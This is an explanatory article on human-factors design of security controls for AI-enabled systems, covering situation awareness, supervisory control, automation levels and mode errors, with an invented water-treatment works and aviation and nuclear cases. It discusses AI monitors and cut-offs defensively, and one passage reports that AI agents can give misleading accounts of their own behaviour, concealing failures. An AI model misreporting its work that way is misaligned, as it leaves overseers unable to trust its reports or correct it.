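# Human-factors engineering for security controls on AI-enabled systems: how operators know the system's state, the safe next action and who decides

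## What an operator has to know, and how that knowledge is lost

Human-factors engineering is the design of equipment, displays, procedures and jobs around what people can perceive, remember and do. During the Second World War, Alphonse Chapanis, a pioneer of the field, studied landing crashes that investigators had classed as pilot error. The crashes happened only in certain types of aircraft, where the controls for the wheels and flaps sat side by side and pilots reaching for one moved the other. Designers responded by putting a distinct rubber fitting on each control. *The Role of Human Factors Engineering in Cybersecurity* (Bhaskar, 2023) retells the case for security staff, who usually respond to human error with more awareness training.

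The same reasoning applies to security controls on AI-enabled systems, in which a learned model recommends or carries out actions. The model may be an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. A security control is a technical or procedural measure that prevents, detects or limits harmful action by or through the system, whether the cause is a fault in the model or an intruder with access to it. Many of these controls rely on an operator, the person who watches and directs the system while it runs, whether in a control room, cockpit, hospital ward or security centre, or at a developer's screen.

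At any moment, the operator has to know what state the system is in, what they can safely do next, and who decides. System state covers what the system is doing now, the authority it is acting under, the data it is using, and its health. The decision owner is the person or system with both the right and the duty to make a given decision at a given moment.

Security controls fail when the operator does not know the system's state, the safe next action or who decides. An approval step, where the system waits for a person to allow or refuse an action, offers little protection if that person cannot tell what the action will do or whether refusing it is safe. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), on AI agents in digital and physical settings, describes two such failures. A user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of its low-level commands, and a user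 who is asked only after an irreversible action is merely being notified and can no longer control it. A cut-off removes the system's power to act, so whoever uses it needs to know what will run the process afterwards. A monitor raises an alarm when it detects signs of trouble, but the alarm protects nothing until somebody understands it and knows that it is their job to respond.

### An invented example: the water-treatment works

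An operator might run a treatment plant that draws water from a river and supplies a town. Pumps add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together, and the clumps sink in settling tanks. Sand filters catch what remains. Chlorine then kills bacteria in a contact tank, and the water flows to a covered reservoir that holds about eight hours' supply. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, too little chlorine lets bacteria through, and a large overdose of either makes the water unfit to drink. A change in the coagulant dose takes about two hours to show at the filters, and a change in the chlorine dose takes about forty minutes to show at the outlet of the contact tank.

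An AI system reads the sensors for flow, cloudiness, acidity and chlorine, forecasts the condition of the river and works out a dose for each chemical every fifteen minutes. It has three modes, a mode being a setting in which the same input or event makes the system behave in one particular way:

- Advise: the AI displays its recommended doses, and the operator enters any change.
- Act after approval: the AI prepares a change, and the system waits for the operator to allow or refuse it.
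- Act within limits: the AI changes the doses itself, inside a range and a maximum rate of change that the process engineer has fixed. For anything beyond those limits it has to ask for approval.

A security monitor, a separate program on its own computer, compares the AI's commands with the sensor readings and network traffic and raises an alarm when they are inconsistent. The monitor cannot stop the AI, but the operator has a desk switch that cuts off the AI's access to the dosing pumps. A simple fallback controller then takes over and keeps each dose in proportion to the flow, at a ratio the operator sets. The operator can also run the pumps by hand, read the dial on each pump, and test a water sample at a bench in about ten minutes. If the treated water is in doubt, the operator can close the valve to the reservoir and let the town draw on the stored water. This is the works' safe state,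 a condition that keeps the process from doing harm while people find out what is wrong, and it lasts about eight hours.

One operator works each twelve-hour shift and is alone at night. The process engineer works by day and answers the phone at night. An outside supplier trains the AI model, maintains it remotely and issues a new version about once a month.

At two in the morning, the monitor raises an alarm because the AI has increased the coagulant dose four times in an hour. The AI may be right because heavy rain upstream has reached the intake, or mud may have covered a sensor. The operator has to find out which mode the AI is in and what it is reading. The operator also has to remember that the fallback ignores cloudiness, so cutting off the AI during a real flood would leave the dose too low unless somebody kept raising the ratio. And the operator needs to know whether this is a matter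 for the control room, the engineer asleep at home, or the supplier, who may have installed a new version the previous afternoon.

### Situation awareness

The knowledge an operator needs is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an American engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, first formally defined the term in 1988. Her model has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. Each level depends on the one before it, and each can fail separately.

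Bhaskar describes a failure of perception in a hospital. Staff were moving critically ill patients in and out of intensive care with a portable monitor that showed stable heart rate and blood pressure. Somebody had left the monitor in a demonstration mode that displays simulated readings, and the staff did not notice the only sign of this, a small letter D in a corner of the screen. This was a mode error, because the staff acted correctly for a mode the monitor was not in.

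An operator can misunderstand the system's state even when every reading is in view. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) points out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the chlorine solution at the works slowly loses its strength. The AI runs the pump faster, so the chlorine reading at the outlet stays normal. An operator who sees both the pump speed and the chlorine reading may not recognise the fault until the pump reaches its maximum speed and the chlorine reading falls.

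The third level fails when people misjudge what the machine will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced software developers supervising coding agents treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions. The developers have read and understood the plan, but the agent may still do something else.

Critics of the concept object that it can become circular when an operator's error is blamed on lost awareness and then cited as proof of that loss. A designer can avoid this by listing beforehand the facts the operator must know in each situation. For the night alarm, these would include the active mode, the age and source of the cloudiness reading, the current dose, and what the fallback will do.

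### Supervisory control and Bainbridge's argument

When the AI at the works acts within limits, the operator's job is supervisory control, which means directing a machine that does the work. The encyclopedia article *Supervisory control* quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, in which a computer runs its own control loop around the process while one or more people program it from time to time and continually receive information from it. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships and patient monitoring. They noted that a single decision in these jobs can have very serious consequences, and that the operator must take in a lot of information quickly to decide well.

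Bainbridge explained why this arrangement weakens the abilities it depends on. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over needs manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. A former expert who has spent months watching a screen may make it oscillate too, and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are the cause. Taking over also requires more skill than ordinary operation, because it is usually needed when the plant is behaving abnormally.

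Knowledge of the process fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge recorded a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would have no chance to acquire. Operators also need short-lived knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge, but an operator called to an automated plant by an alarm has to act without it.

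Bainbridge cited Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms are therefore needed, but somebody must then notice when they stop working. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty arises when a computer is in charge because it decides faster than a person and on more variables, since no person can then check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough to run the process, it is unclear how far this judgement can be trusted.

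Bainbridge ran no experiment of her own, and some of the studies she reviewed found that automation helped. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots facing an aircraft emergency planned more when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think. Automation can leave an overloaded person better informed by reducing their workload. Her argument applies most strongly to quiet, reliable systems, and she concluded that the most successful ones, where operators seldom step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

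Researchers now call the combined loss of awareness and skill in people who only monitor automation the out-of-the-loop problem. Automation bias is a separate problem, the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation, or the absence of an alarm, without checking other evidence. At the works, an operator might accept a dose that a bench test would have shown to be wrong, or skip the test because the monitor has raised no alarm. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which even experts relied too much on AI, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses a coding agent in an unfamiliar programming language. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

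### Knowing and being able to act

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant signs are available in time and the person notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires a person with the authority, skill and willingness to step in, and an available action that would reduce the risk in the circumstances.

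Suppose management forbids the operator to use the cut-off without the engineer's consent, and the engineer doesn't answer the phone. The operator can see that the AI is following a broken sensor, but the dose keeps rising. Now suppose the operator is free to use the cut-off, but the screen shows only the current dose, not the mode or the data behind it. The operator might then use the cut-off too late, or use it when the river really is filthy and the AI is right. Neither arrangement is a safeguard, because the operator lacks authority in the first and information in the second. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control.

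The phrase "human in the loop" helps sustain that illusion. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace it to a confusion between two kinds of loop. Keeping a colleague in the loop means passing on information, usually without expecting the colleague to act. In Sheridan's control loop, sensors supply information and commands go back to the machine. A person who receives every report but cannot send commands is only in the first kind of loop. Wilson and colleagues also cite a survey of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse overall than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. Because the survey covers such varied tasks, it does not settle whether a person is worth having for the rare dangerous case, but it does mean that a person's presence is not in itself evidence of protection.

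*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) also lists, among the conditions of effective supervision, enough time to act before the harm unfolds and a manageable number of things to supervise. Bainbridge concluded that if a process can go wrong within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and that if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. The two-hour delay at the filters gives the operator of the works time to think, but a wrong dose has been entering the water for two hours by the time the filters show it.

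### What is different about AI

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Endsley argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply forty years later and that AI adds difficulties of its own. For example, people struggle to understand AI and to see its limits.

An engineer can write down how the fallback controller at the works will respond to any flow, but nobody can do the same for an AI agent. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers build agents to be flexible, so no one can list all their possible sequences of actions and failures in advance, and that testing multi-step behaviour thoroughly costs more than most organisations deploying agents can afford. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military systems, found that most of the literature on what information operators need is based on software that performs the same way at every use. Learned models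 can also perform poorly on data only slightly different from their training data, which leaves the operator with unexpected work. A supervisor is supposed to recognise when the machine has left the range in which it is competent, but the limits of that range are hard to see with a learned model.

The speed and volume of output vary between systems. The AI at the works produces forty-eight sets of recommendations in a twelve-hour shift, and a diligent operator could look at every one. A coding agent generates reasoning, commands and messages between its components faster than its user can meaningfully review them, and a user who must approve step after step develops approval fatigue. Bainbridge's evidence from process plants and flight decks therefore applies more directly to the works than to coding agents, whose users may be unable to check each decision even at the start. Agents can also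 give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures, so a user who reads everything may still be misled. Mitchell and colleagues' argument about lost skill is less settled, because theirs is a position paper and much of its evidence comes from coding agents, chatbots and essay writing, over periods shorter than a control-room career.

An operator's knowledge of the AI can also go out of date. The right output for a given input can change while the model stays the same, which engineers call concept drift. At the works, a new factory upstream could cause this. The supplier's monthly version can also change how the model behaves without changing the screen. If operators learn a process by acting on it and seeing the result, as Bainbridge held, then each new version makes part of what they learned obsolete, and they may not know which part. The National Academies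 committee called for a process that tracks software changes and their unintended effects on human work, and for routine feedback from users after each update.

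## Deciding what the AI does and what the operator does

The designer of the works has to decide which jobs the AI gets before drawing a screen or setting an alarm. Designers commonly automate whatever machines can do and leave people the rest, which the engineering blog *Kitchen Soap* (2013) discusses as the left-over principle. The blog quotes Chapanis as calling it reasonable to mechanise everything that can be mechanised. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people and machines work together, accept the idea only where somebody can guarantee that the automation will always work correctly and never suddenly need an operator's help. No supplier can guarantee that for a learned model. The designer therefore starts from the decisions an operator may have to make, including those that the AI normally makes but the operator must make when it fails.

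### Listing the operator's decisions

Endsley developed a method called goal-directed task analysis for drawing up such a list. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, breaks each goal into subgoals, and asks which decisions each subgoal involves. For each decision, the analyst asks what the operator would need to perceive, understand and foresee. The questions cover what the operator would ideally know, regardless of what the current screens show, because an analysis of existing screens would carry their gaps into the new design.

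One goal at the works is to keep the coagulant dose matched to the river, which requires deciding whether the current dose suits the water now arriving. The operator needs to see the cloudiness reading, its age and the current dose, understand whether a rise in cloudiness comes from the river or a dirty sensor, and predict how the water will look when it reaches the filters. For security controls, the designer should also record how long the operator has to decide and what harm a wrong or late decision would cause.

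| Decision | Information needed | Time available | Harm if wrong or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the coagulant dose right? | Cloudiness reading and its age, bench test, current dose, river forecast | About two hours before the water reaches the filters | Cloudy water, or an overdose that makes it unfit to drink |
| Is the chlorine dose right? | Chlorine reading, bench test, pump speed, flow | About forty minutes before the water leaves the contact tank | Bacteria in the supply, or an overdose |
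| Should the operator cut off the AI? | Active mode, whether a bench test matches the AI's readings, the dose the fallback will apply | As for the chemical concerned | The AI goes on following a false reading, or the fallback doses too little in a flood |
| Should the operator close the reservoir valve? | Quality of the treated water, reservoir level | Until doubtful water leaves the contact tank | Bad water mixes with the stored supply, or the town uses up stored water needlessly |
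| Can the AI have the pumps back? | Cause of the fault, evidence of repair, the dose the AI would now set | No fixed limit while the fallback's dose is right | The fault returns |

Both dosing decisions call for a bench test because the sensor in doubt also feeds the AI. The times run from when the wrong dose begins. If the alarm for a chlorine fault takes half an hour to sound, the operator has ten minutes left, just long enough for the test.

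The method depends on people who know the work, but at a new installation nobody has yet supervised the AI. Experienced operators can describe the river and the pumps. To learn what they would need when the AI fails, the analyst has to invent failures and talk through them with the operators.

### Searching for unsafe control actions

Interviews tend to reveal the problems operators already expect. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more systematic way to find the others. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed it on the principle that accidents are failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

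The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of who controls what. At the works, the engineer sets the AI's limits, the AI commands the pumps, the operator can override the AI, and readings return to all of them. For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks when it would be hazardous:

- to give it;
- to withhold it;
- to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
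- to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

Each hazardous case is an unsafe control action. The analyst looks for its possible causes, such as a false reading that gives the operator a wrong understanding of the process, and writes requirements to prevent them.

An operator can create a hazard by not using the cut-off switch when mud on a sensor is driving the dose up, or by using it in a real flood if nobody raises the fallback's ratio. Using it an hour late sends an hour's badly treated water towards the filters, and leaving the fallback unattended for a whole shift is hazardous if the river changes. An ordinary list of component failures would miss the flood case because no component is broken. Analysing that case with STPA leads to a requirement that the desk show the dose the fallback will apply before the operator presses the switch.

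In *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure*, Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026) account for changes in an operator's performance, which safety analysts often assume is constant. They break the operator's job into steps, record the thinking each step demands, and compare how workload, fatigue and time pressure affect that thinking in normal running, during a cyber-attack and in a prolonged disruption. In their illustration, an operator under pressure during a suspected intrusion misreads security and operational alerts because they share the same format, and starts the response too late. They treat this delay as the unsafe control action and set a requirement that security-critical alerts look different and must be acknowledged. They present the framework as a proof of concept and have not yet tested it in a working plant.

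Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that engineers using STPA cannot list every unsafe control action at the design stage, especially when AI components change their behaviour in use, because the number of possible system states grows exponentially with the number of variables. He proposes defining a limited set of operating scenarios and moving to a safe mode whenever the situation fits none of them. His proposal is untested, but the works can easily adopt its default by having the operator close the reservoir valve whenever they cannot tell what is wrong with the treated water.

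### Stages and levels of automation

The designer can use this list to choose how much of each decision to automate. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and deliver the drug through a pump. Designers can automate each stage separately, so doctors might still choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis.

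Each stage can also be automated at different levels. When choosing an action, a machine at a low level offers a person several options. At a higher level it picks one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides alone. Higher levels and later stages both raise the degree of automation, which is how much of the work the machine does. At best, researchers can rank systems by degree of automation. They cannot always do so, because they have no common unit for comparing a system that fully automates the analysis with one that analyses less but also suggests an action.

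The AI at the works calculates a dose in every mode, so even in Advise mode it does much of the choosing. A system limited to analysis would show the state of the river and the likely effects of several doses, and the operator would choose the dose.

### Europe's classes of AI in aviation

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) classifies AI into four levels by the authority it has. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or feeding into a decision. Level 1 AI assists a person who decides. Level 2 AI decides or acts automatically under human oversight. Level 3 AI operates with little or no real-time human intervention.

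EASA (2026) opened Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI for comment in June, with a deadline of 12 August. This draft is the latest edition of the agency's guidance and the first to cover Level 3. EASA's terms of reference for its rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, build on the previous edition, which stops at Level 2. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft, AI at Level 1A helps a person perceive more clearly, and at Level 1B it helps the person choose. Level 2 covers cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). At Level 3A, a person watches from a distance and can step in when alerted, and at Level 3B no person takes part.

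In the previous edition, from March 2024, EASA explained how cooperation and collaboration differ within Level 2. Under cooperation, designers fix in advance which tasks the AI performs in each situation. Under collaboration, the AI and the user can reassign tasks as they go, so they have to communicate. In both, each task belongs to either the user or the AI, never both at once. For example, if the AI manages speed during a descent while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude, the pilot does not touch the throttles.

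Risk depends only partly on authority. Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as treating safety impact as a separate criterion. At the works, Advise corresponds roughly to Level 1B and Act within limits to Level 2A. But an operator who looks up only when the monitor raises an alarm is in practice doing the Level 3A job, even if the design documents give a lower level. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The designer should answer that question for a single operator at two in the morning before claiming the lower level.

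### What more automation does to the operator

Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published the main evidence on this in 2014, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, treating results as tied unless they differed statistically significantly. They measured how well the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the rankings match and −1 when they are opposite, and averaged it across experiments.

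| Outcome as the degree of automation rose | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation thus went with better routine work, lower workload, poorer awareness and poorer recovery. The result for routine performance was the most consistent. Workload fell in six experiments but rose sharply in two, and awareness fell in five but improved in two. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, a later defence of the finding, explain the nickname in their title: the higher the tree, the harder it falls. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

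The losses became marked when automation chose the action as well as analysing information. In the six experiments where it did so, tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team attributes this to people keeping a better grasp of the situation when they choose actions themselves. The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks, because it appears to come from only two experiments, both by members of the same team. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) provides related evidence from a task in which a computer found and identified targets. Participants who kept control of the weapon release responded faster on a monitoring task than those under full automation. This suggests they stayed more alert, but it does not show that they would have recovered better from a failure.

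The meta-analysis also undermines the common advice to choose a medium degree of automation. It found no point up to which automation brought benefits without some loss. None of the experiments had given participants practice with automation failures beforehand, so the results do not show how much of the loss training could prevent.

### The nuclear simulator and the dispute

Most of the participants were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning identify the four experiments with other participants, who included air traffic controllers, airline pilots and military staff. More automation improved routine performance in one experiment, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. None showed poorer awareness or recovery, although not all of them measured both.

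In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report data from a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at three higher degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning report that awareness rose with the degree of automation, but they found no effect on workload or on performance after a failure. They advise designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

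Their earlier conference slides add some support. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes an experiment in another nuclear simulator, where automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming awareness or the response to failures. Most of the participants were engineers, who worked alone and did not have to use the system. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated reactor from cold start-up to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases, but after closer analysis they concluded that performance had not declined as expected.

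Wickens and colleagues replied that the main experiment did not properly test the trade-off. In that experiment, a plant valve failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. A more capable assistant might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but that is little evidence of how the crew would cope if the assistant gave wrong instructions. The awareness measure was also doubtful because it recorded whether operators knew which plant readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

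Other objections concern the study's size and design. With eight crews in each condition, it might have missed a real difference. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failure. Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did fit the trade-off, and Wickens and colleagues complain that Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings too little weight. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the awareness measure by saying that it detected differences in another experiment at the same laboratory. That result shows the measure can detect differences, but not that it measures how well operators know the plant's current state.

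### What a designer may conclude

The objection about the valve matters most for security. A security control has to work when the AI is following a false reading or an intruder's commands, and the nuclear experiment included neither condition. The experiment gives reason to doubt that automation always makes skilled crews less aware, and it suggests that good tools can help them with faults elsewhere in the plant, but it doesn't show that they can recover when the tool itself is wrong.

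The meta-analysis is closer to the case that matters, but its participants were mostly novices doing laboratory tasks. It measured recovery by how well people worked by hand after the automation had broken down completely. An AI that has gone wrong may keep producing plausible doses, so the operator has to notice the fault before manual skill can help. The experiments on both sides also predate today's AI agents.

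A designer can expect more automation to improve routine performance, but should assume that recovering from failures will be harder once the AI chooses the actions, unless tests with the system's own operators show otherwise. Automating the gathering and analysis of information is usually safer, although an operator may still trust a bad analysis. The evidence does not support choosing the degree of automation from a fixed scale. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that began with rigid levels of cockpit automation. Several abandoned those levels after finding that pilots combined functions such as the autopilot and automatic throttle in ways that no single scale could describe.

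### The allocation at the works

The AI gathers and analyses the readings continuously, because a person cannot watch steady numbers closely for a whole shift. The operator does a bench test every four hours, both to check the water independently of the AI's sensors and to stay familiar with it.

The AI also adjusts the coagulant dose within limits, day and night, without the operator approving each change. Approving forty-eight small changes a shift would soon become a reflex, and the two-hour delay before the water reaches the filters leaves time to correct a mistake. The engineer sets the range so that a wrong dose within it could leave the water cloudy but not unfit to drink. The pump controllers enforce the range on the AI's commands, so an intruder who takes over the AI cannot set a dose outside it.

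Larger coagulant changes need the operator's approval. They are most likely when the river is unusual or a sensor is wrong, which is also when the AI is least dependable. The screen first shows the readings and the forecast, and the operator chooses a dose before seeing the AI's. This way the operator keeps practising how to choose an action, the stage at which automation harmed recovery most in the meta-analysis.

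For chlorine, the engineer makes the AI's range so narrow that any substantial change needs approval, because the operator has only forty minutes to catch an error and no later stage of treatment would catch it. The engineer doesn't give each chemical its own mode because two chemicals with three modes each would leave the operator nine combinations to track.

The operator alone works the cut-off and needs nobody's permission. The monitor does not trigger it automatically, because its alarm may mean a real flood, which the fallback cannot handle unaided. A fault here does harm slowly enough for a person to find the cause first. The operator also closes the reservoir valve, on suspicion alone, because a needless closure does little harm for the first few hours and a late one could leave the stored water contaminated. The engineer decides when to return control of the pumps to the AI. That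 decision can wait while the fallback is dosing correctly, and somebody has to establish the cause first.

On one day shift a week, the AI runs in Advise mode and the operator works out and enters every dose. The AI's recommendations stay hidden until afterwards. The works loses some efficiency on those days, but operators keep using the skills they would need if the AI failed at night.

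## Showing which mode the system is in

The AI at the works changes doses itself for most of the week, but on one day shift it only advises. An operator who forgets this may see the river turn brown and wait for the AI to respond, though it has no authority over the pumps on that shift. This is a mode error, as when the hospital staff trusted a monitor left in its demonstration mode. Avoiding such errors takes mode awareness, which *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) defines as the ability to track and anticipate how an automated system behaves.

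### Modes that change without a command

The first research on mode errors dealt with word processors and similar devices, which changed mode only when the user did something. Users therefore had a cue to when the mode changed, and a mistake usually showed up quickly. The automation on an airliner can also change mode on its own, either when it reaches a target or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition. The pilots then have no particular reason to look at the display at that moment, so to catch the change they must know the rules well enough to expect it. Pilots who miss it may fail to step in because they believe the automation is still doing what they asked.

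Sarter and Woods studied the flight management system, a computer that can follow a programmed route from take-off to landing. A pilot can set it to climb at a fixed rate. If the climb is so steep that the speed leaves its target range, the system switches by itself to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb may change sharply.

A pilot's command can also trigger a mode that the pilot did not ask for. Sarter and Woods describe the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. A pilot selected a lower altitude, and because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, this put it into a mode that let the engines idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

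Operators can miss a mode change even when the display announces it. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 per cent of changes on a display that briefly draws a green box round the new mode's name. In a 1995 simulator experiment, researchers made the vertical mode change without a command, and 11 of 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path, although the display announced every change normally. Rosenkrans also quotes a Boeing 737 captain whose aircraft left its heading mode after hitting another aircraft's wake. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control corrected them, when they were about 70 degrees off course.

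*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that the risk of surprise is greatest when automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do. Flight crews generally discovered their mistake from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and seldom from the displays. At the water treatment works, operators make the equivalent discovery when they see cloudy water at the filters, two hours after the dose went wrong.

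### What airline pilots missed

Sarter and Woods began by asking 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to describe times when the flight management system had surprised them, and received 135 replies. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. Another 54 concerned data entries that the system rejected, most often because the airline ran three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same instruction. The error message did not help pilots find the right format, and some of these problems contributed to aircraft deviating from their assigned altitudes.

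The researchers then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft on a simulator. The pilots soon mastered routine operations, but in the last training sessions many still did not fully understand how the modes worked together.

For the main experiment, twenty pilots flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on airline routes and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor acted as the other pilot and as air traffic control. Sarter and Woods built the trip around events that would expose a misunderstanding of the modes and questioned the pilots during quiet periods.

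One question was how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still automatically advancing the engine controls to take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they will move forward again.

| What the pilot had to know | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle when abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 4 said so at once, one of them without knowing why it mattered |
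| The two main mode indications that appear during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| The altitude below which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew it |
| How to leave the automatic approach mode if told to turn away from traffic | 3 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

Three of the pilots who left out the autothrottle could explain afterwards what it does during take-off, so they had the knowledge but didn't use it. Others were unaware of the gap in their knowledge, and one said, "I never knew that I did not know this." An assessor therefore learns little by asking operators whether they understand the modes.

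During the descent, Sarter and Woods also switched off the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign on the main display was that the guidance symbols vanished. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods conclude that making something disappear may be a poor way to indicate a fault.

The experiment cannot show how often airline pilots make these errors in service, because it was small, the pilots were volunteers, and most of the results in the table come from what they said they would do. Gaps in pilots' knowledge can last because routine flights rarely expose them. Fewer than a third of the pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. Similarly, an operator who has run the AI at the works for a year without trouble may never have met the cases in which its modes behave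 differently.

### Commanded state and actual state

Operators who watch the display carefully can still go wrong if it shows what the machine has been told to do and they assume the machine has done it. Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as intended. The reactor shut down automatically, the pressure fell, and the control system cut the current that had opened the valve. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open.

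A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that a valve had closed. The designers had connected the light to the current that opened the valve, so it showed only that the current was off. No instrument on the panel directly measured the valve's position. A temperature gauge further along the pipe gave high readings, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the operators were used to them.

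Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, the instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank to which the valve was attached, so the operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. By the time somebody closed a second valve in the same pipe, the core was badly short of cooling, and about half of it eventually melted. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) describes other obstacles in the control room, including confusing alarms and a printer that delivered status reports one line at a time, too slowly for the operators to act on.

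The accident is the standard illustration of the rule that displays should show the actual state, not the commanded state. A sensor on the valve itself, or one that measured flow through it, would have revealed the leak. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required plants to install direct indications of this kind. Showing the command beside the measurement is better still if there is room for both, because a mismatch between them reveals the fault.

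A display can follow this rule and still leave its users mistaken. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that gives vertical guidance to that runway was out of service, so the crew were judging the descent by eye. The pilot at the controls was an experienced captain who was training on the 777.

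The aircraft was too high, so the captain selected a mode for changing altitude, intending to descend faster. The altitude on the panel was set to 3,000 feet in case of a second landing attempt, and the aircraft was already below that, so the autopilot began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engine controls back to idle. In that combination of modes, his action put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the engine controls where the pilot put them and does not maintain speed.

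The captain believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft at its target speed of 137 knots. By the time the crew tried to climb away, the speed had fallen to about 103 knots and it was too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's handling of the descent and their failure to monitor the speed. It also found that the complexity of the automation and poor explanations of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had contributed.

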